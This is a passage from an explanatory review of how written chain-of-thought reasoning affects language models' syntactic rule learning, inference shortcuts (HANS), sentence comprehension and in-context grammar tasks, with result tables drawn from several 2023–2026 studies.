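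Comparing published versions cannot isolate the effect of each training stage, because each developer applied the stages in one order. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a stage's effect depends on the training before it. For example, a short period of supervised fine-tuning made a model better at learning from a stronger one, whereas a model that had already improved through RLVR could get worse.

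To test the claim about RLHF itself, researchers would have to apply different methods to copies of one base model, as Chen and Jumelet recommend for minimal pairs. One group of copies could learn from demonstrations alone, and another from the same demonstrations followed by RLHF. A third could replace RLHF with an equal amount of further fine-tuning on highly rated answers, which would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of human ratings. Each group would need several random seeds.

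## Does writing out the reasoning help?

In the 2023 experiments, making a model write out its reasoning did not reliably lead it to the hierarchical rule, and on the inference test it usually lowered accuracy. Later models, trained to reason at length, understand complicated sentences much better when they do. There is less evidence that reasoning helps a model infer a rule from examples, which the question and tense tasks require.

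### Describing a sentence in words or in code

Mueller and colleagues wrote a short piece of reasoning, or trace, for each exemplar and placed it between the sentence and its answer. The model then had to write a trace of its own for the new sentence before answering. They tried two formats, verbal and code. For "My zebras have amused the walrus", a simplified verbal trace would be:

> The main subject is "my zebras". The main auxiliary is "have". The main verb is "amused" and its object is "the walrus". Put the auxiliary first.

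The code format stores the same parts as Python variables, then combines them. In simplified form:

```
main_subject = "my zebras"
main_auxiliary = "have"
main_verb = "amused"
main_object = "the walrus"
question = main_auxiliary + main_subject + main_verb + main_object
```

For tense reinflection, the code matches each noun with the verbs it is the subject of. The correct entry for "Your peacocks that admired the raven remembered your vulture" is `{"peacocks": ["admired", "remembered"], "raven": [], "vulture": []}`, because "peacocks" is the subject of both verbs.

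Without the traces, the exemplars fit both rules. A trace that identifies the main subject and main verb phrase comes close to stating the hierarchical rule, so a model that followed the traces should do better on the OOD sentences.

### The effect on questions and tenses

On question formation, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy on the ID test but not on the OOD test. The pattern was clearest with the verbal format, and models trained on code also showed it with the code format. On tense reinflection, verbal reasoning lowered ID and OOD accuracy by about the same amount, while the code format left ID accuracy unchanged and lowered OOD accuracy.

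Choosing a prompt by its in-distribution score would have favoured verbal reasoning for questions, which brought no gain on the sentences that distinguish the rules. The reasoning traces probably failed to help because a model still has to analyse the unfamiliar sentence. Writing out the reasoning does not correct the error if the model mistakes the auxiliary in the relative clause for the main one.

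Code-davinci-002 and GPT-4, the two strongest models overall, were exceptions. Both seemed to improve with the code format and scored 97% or more with it in a follow-up experiment.

### The effect on inference shortcuts

Mueller and colleagues used only the verbal format on HANS, the test for inference shortcuts. The table shows accuracy with verbal reasoning, followed in brackets by the change in percentage points from the direct prompt.

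| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Average of the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 97 (+5) | 59 (−22) | 78 (−8.5) |
| GPT-4 | 97 (0) | 58 (−6) | 77.5 (−3) |
| text-davinci-002 | 97 (+25) | 57 (−34) | 77 (−4.5) |
| PaLM | 99 (+1) | 55 (−5) | 77 (−2) |
| Llama 2 | 98 (+4) | 51 (−17) | 74.5 (−6.5) |
| text-davinci-003 | 100 (+3) | 48 (−22) | 74 (−9.5) |
| CodeLlama | 68 (−21) | 79 (+10) | 73.5 (−5.5) |
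| Flan-PaLM | 100 (0) | 46 (+7) | 73 (+3.5) |
| GPT-3 | 99 (+43) | 2 (−80) | 50.5 (−18.5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 (−74) | 9 (−30) | 8.5 (−52) |

Most models became more likely to answer "yes", which is the answer the shortcuts lead to. GPT-3 was the most extreme case, with its non-entailment accuracy falling from 82% to 2% because it accepted nearly every inference, valid or not. CodeLlama's non-entailment accuracy rose from 69% to 79%, but it also rejected many more valid inferences and its average fell. Flan-PaLM was the only model whose average rose, and its gain of 3.5 points on 600 pairs could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did far worse than guessing on both labels, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer.

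With verbal reasoning, code-davinci-002 still rejected 94% of the false inferences based on lexical overlap, such as those that swap subject and object, but its rejection rate for false inferences based on constituents fell from 74% to 35%. Identifying subjects and objects helps with the first type, but the second also depends on the meaning of words such as "if".

The traces also contained mistakes. In one printed example, the model had to decide whether "The lawyer was advised by the actor" means that the lawyer advised the actor. It named the actor as the subject of the second sentence, assigned "was advised" to that sentence as well, and answered "Yes".

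### Whether the answers matched the reasoning

A wrong answer after written reasoning could come from bad reasoning that the model followed or from good reasoning that it ignored. The code format made it possible to tell which, because a program can read the value of each variable. Mueller and colleagues measured how often the values were correct (reasoning accuracy) and how often the final answer agreed with them (faithfulness).

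For the sentence "The salamanders near my yaks that haven't entertained your unicorn have amused the newt," the reasoning is accurate about the subject if the model sets `main_subject` to "The salamanders". The answer is then faithful on that point if it begins "Have the salamanders", but not if it begins "Have the yaks". For questions, the researchers also checked the main verb phrase and the object. For tense reinflection, they checked whether the model listed each noun, attached each verb to its subject, and made the verb in its answer agree in number with that subject.

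Code-davinci-002, GPT-4, the two PaLM models and CodeLlama scored highest on both reasoning accuracy and faithfulness. Across models, each of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.71 with OOD accuracy. They had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, so models that reasoned badly also tended to depart from their own reasoning.

These correlations do not show that good reasoning caused good answers. A model that is better at learning from prompts would probably do better on all three measures, even if its trace had no influence on its answer. The measures also overlap by construction, because a correct trace followed by a correct answer always counts as faithful. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed to learn the tasks at all, could account for part of the correlation. To test for causation, researchers could change a value in the trace, for example by replacing the main subject with the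 wrong noun, and see whether the answer changed with it. Mueller and colleagues left the causal question to future work.

### Changing the names of the variables

They did run one experiment that altered the reasoning directly. The variable names in the code prompts, such as `main_subject`, are also grammatical terms, so a model might have been relying on their meanings. They first replaced the names with invented words such as "wug" and "dax", always using the same word for the same part of the sentence. They then swapped the real names, so that `main_vp` held the subject and `main_object` held the verb phrase.

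| Variable names | code-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 97% → 76% | 97% → 96% |
| Real names, swapped | 98% → 83% | 97% → 97% |

Code-davinci-002 lost 21 points with invented names and 15 with swapped ones. With 100 test sentences, both drops are too large to be chance, but the difference between them could be. The model evidently relied on the terms themselves. GPT-4 did about equally well with any names, so it could work out from the exemplars what each variable stood for. The two models scored nearly the same on the original prompt but used it in different ways.

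### Inferring a rule from examples

Since 2023, developers have trained reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, without a worked trace in the prompt. Several studies have tested whether reasoning helps a model infer rules from examples, but none of them used the question task.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, gave 16 models nine sets of rule-learning tasks, including COGS, where the model translates sentences into logical forms. The exemplars showed only inputs and outputs. On average, direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often than answers given after written reasoning. The relative gap was about 42% on symbolic puzzles and 10% on language tasks. On the two sets where the researchers could vary the number of exemplars, this gap grew as they added more.

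They traced part of the loss to the distance that reasoning puts between the exemplars and the answer. When they had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. Moving a model's own reasoning to the start of the prompt, before the exemplars, recovered much of the loss, though answering directly was still more accurate.

The models were also poor at stating rules. On a small artificial language called MiniSCAN, 16.7% of their answers after written reasoning were right, but they both stated the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases. Many of the correct answers must therefore have come from the same unstated pattern-matching that produces direct answers. The traces in the 2023 syntax prompts supplied most of the rule, so this weakness should have mattered less there, but the added distance would still apply.

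Training a model to reason did not remove the problem. The table shows results on COGS for reasoning models and for ordinary models that answered directly.

| Model | How it answered | COGS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Directly | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Directly | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Directly | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Directly | 20.4% |
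| QwQ-32B | Long reasoning | 13.0% |
| o1-mini | Long reasoning | 10.6% |

The best comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 did worse on COGS, but the two scored almost the same across COGS and two sets of puzzles, at 26.8% and 26.5%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as much text.

*Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger loss when it tested eight models on inferring hidden rules in chess, Texas hold'em, dice games and blackjack. Most models inferred the ordinary rules more than 90% of the time. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 reached 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%. The syntax test also involves an unfamiliar case, forming a question from a sentence with a relative clause in the subject, but it never shows the model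 an example of that case, and the rule for forming English questions is not hidden.

Ma and Xu (2025), *Implicit In-Context Learning*, found that the effect of reasoning depended on the type of rule. They taught invented languages to GPT-4o and to the reasoning model o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. In one language, each sentence had two phrases, and each phrase paired a short marker word with a content word of the matching class. After seeing 24 example sentences, the models judged whether 96 others were grammatical. Neither model accepted any ungrammatical sentences, but GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical ones and o3-mini almost none. When asked how it had decided, o3-mini often said it had compared each sentence with the examples it had memorised.

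o3-mini was closer to people on plural endings. In one version of the language, five of the nine nouns took the regular ending "-ka". On new nouns, adults in an earlier experiment used "-ka" 65% of the time, o3-mini 76% and GPT-4o 42%. So o3-mini could extend a pattern to new words, but on the sentence task it treated a sentence's absence from the examples as evidence against that sentence.

### Understanding complicated sentences

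Reasoning helps much more when a model has to analyse a sentence in ordinary English. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses 360 sentences with one to six relative clauses nested inside the subject, and 9,720 questions about them. Half the sentences are plausible, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced." The others have the same structure but pair nouns with unlikely verbs, so a model cannot guess who did what from world knowledge.

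The table shows how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions about the implausible sentences, with and without its reasoning mode, extended thinking. Easy questions ask who did what, medium ones include some that require following a chain, such as "What did the entity that was startled do?", and hard ones ask about causes and consequences.

| Nested clauses | Easy, off | Easy, on | Medium, off | Medium, on | Hard, off | Hard, on |
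|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 51% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 93% | 62% | 73% | 29% | 79% |
| 6 | 43% | 92% | 57% | 71% | 16% | 61% |

With six nested clauses, reasoning raised accuracy on the easy questions from 43% to 92%. It also nearly closed the gap with plausible sentences, where accuracy rose from 81% to 95%. This is good evidence that written reasoning can help a model track structure instead of relying on plausibility. But DeepSeek and Gemini models gained more on the plausible sentences.

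With only one nested clause, reasoning lowered accuracy on the medium questions from 95% to 83%. Some of these questions involve counting the people or things in a sentence, and in some traces the model reached the right number and then rejected it. In other traces, a Gemini model chose the verb that made more sense over the one that the structure required. In the question task, which also involves one nested clause, Claude gained only four points on the easy questions because it was already close to perfect.

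Reasoning also helps only if the model is capable enough. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four were kinds of garden-path sentence, which readers tend to misinterpret at first, such as "The chef hired last month worked overtime." The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from switching reasoning on. For GPT-5, where users cannot switch reasoning off, it shows the change from low to high reasoning effort.

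| Model | All seven kinds | Double centre-embedding | Average of garden-path kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −25.7 | −27 | −37.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +6.0 | +35 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | +13.9 | +33 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | +6.6 | +20 | −1.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | +11.1 | −4 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | +17.9 | +19 | +18.5 |
| GPT-5 | +23.6 | 0 | +41.8 |

Reasoning made the smallest Qwen model much worse and GPT-5 much better. GPT-5 did not improve on doubly centre-embedded sentences because it already got 98% of them right. Among the models between these two, the gain did not grow steadily with size. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that centre-embedding strains working memory, which written notes can relieve, whereas a garden-path sentence requires the model to discard its first reading. They ran each reasoning model once per question but averaged results over eight prompts without reasoning, so the individual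 figures are rough.

A model can reason at length even about a simple sentence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about garden-path sentences and comparative illusions (sentences that sound fine until one tries to work out what they compare) than about simple control sentences. But it still commonly wrote about 1,000 tokens on the controls, and sometimes about 3,000.

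Writing out the reasoning helps models less with judging grammar than with understanding meaning. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 models to find grammatical errors in 30 languages, using sentences that linguists had chosen because they were hard for current models. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Switching reasoning on reliably improved translation, but it had a smaller effect on error detection and made some models worse at it.

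Explicit linguistic analysis may be an exception. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) later extended their study, *Large linguistic models*, to newer models and found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was far better than the others at drawing syntactic trees. They suggest that its chain of thought may be the reason, but o1 also differed from the other models in its training.

### Applying a grammar from the prompt

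In another group of tests, the prompt contains the full grammar, so the model only has to apply it. For *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind and asked models whether a given grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. Guessing would score 50%. The reasoning model o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1-mini 63.4%, the reasoning model o4-mini 59.2% and GPT-4.1 53.9%. The margins of error for the last three are wide enough that their order could be due to chance.

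Solving the task properly takes more steps as strings get longer, and with standard methods the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the length. The models' output grew with string length at first but then shrank, even though it was far below their token limits. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, output began to shrink at about the point where they stopped deriving strings from the rules and started guessing from features such as length. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their output shrank in the same way, so they probably made the same switch.

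Reasoning models do worse on more complex types of formal language. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), o3, the best model, scored only 28.6% on one class of context-free languages, which can describe nested phrases. It scored 25.0% and 21.7% on two more complex classes.

Failure on these tests is weak evidence about short English questions, since the grammars have hundreds of arbitrary rules and each question needs only one. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) ran a more relevant test, on translation, in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They invented pairs of languages with nested clauses, put the grammar for both in the prompt, and required the translation to match exactly. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, but its accuracy fell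 sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and less steeply as the sentences got longer.

Changing the order of subject, verb and object made almost no difference to GPT-5, even when it had to put the object first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. Most of the models' errors involved picking the wrong word, inventing one or leaving one untranslated. Agreement caused more trouble than word order, and translation was least accurate when the source language did not mark agreement on verbs but the target language did. Because the prompt states every rule, the test shows that GPT-5 can rearrange phrases according to a given rule, but not whether it would choose the hierarchical rule from eight ambiguous exemplars.
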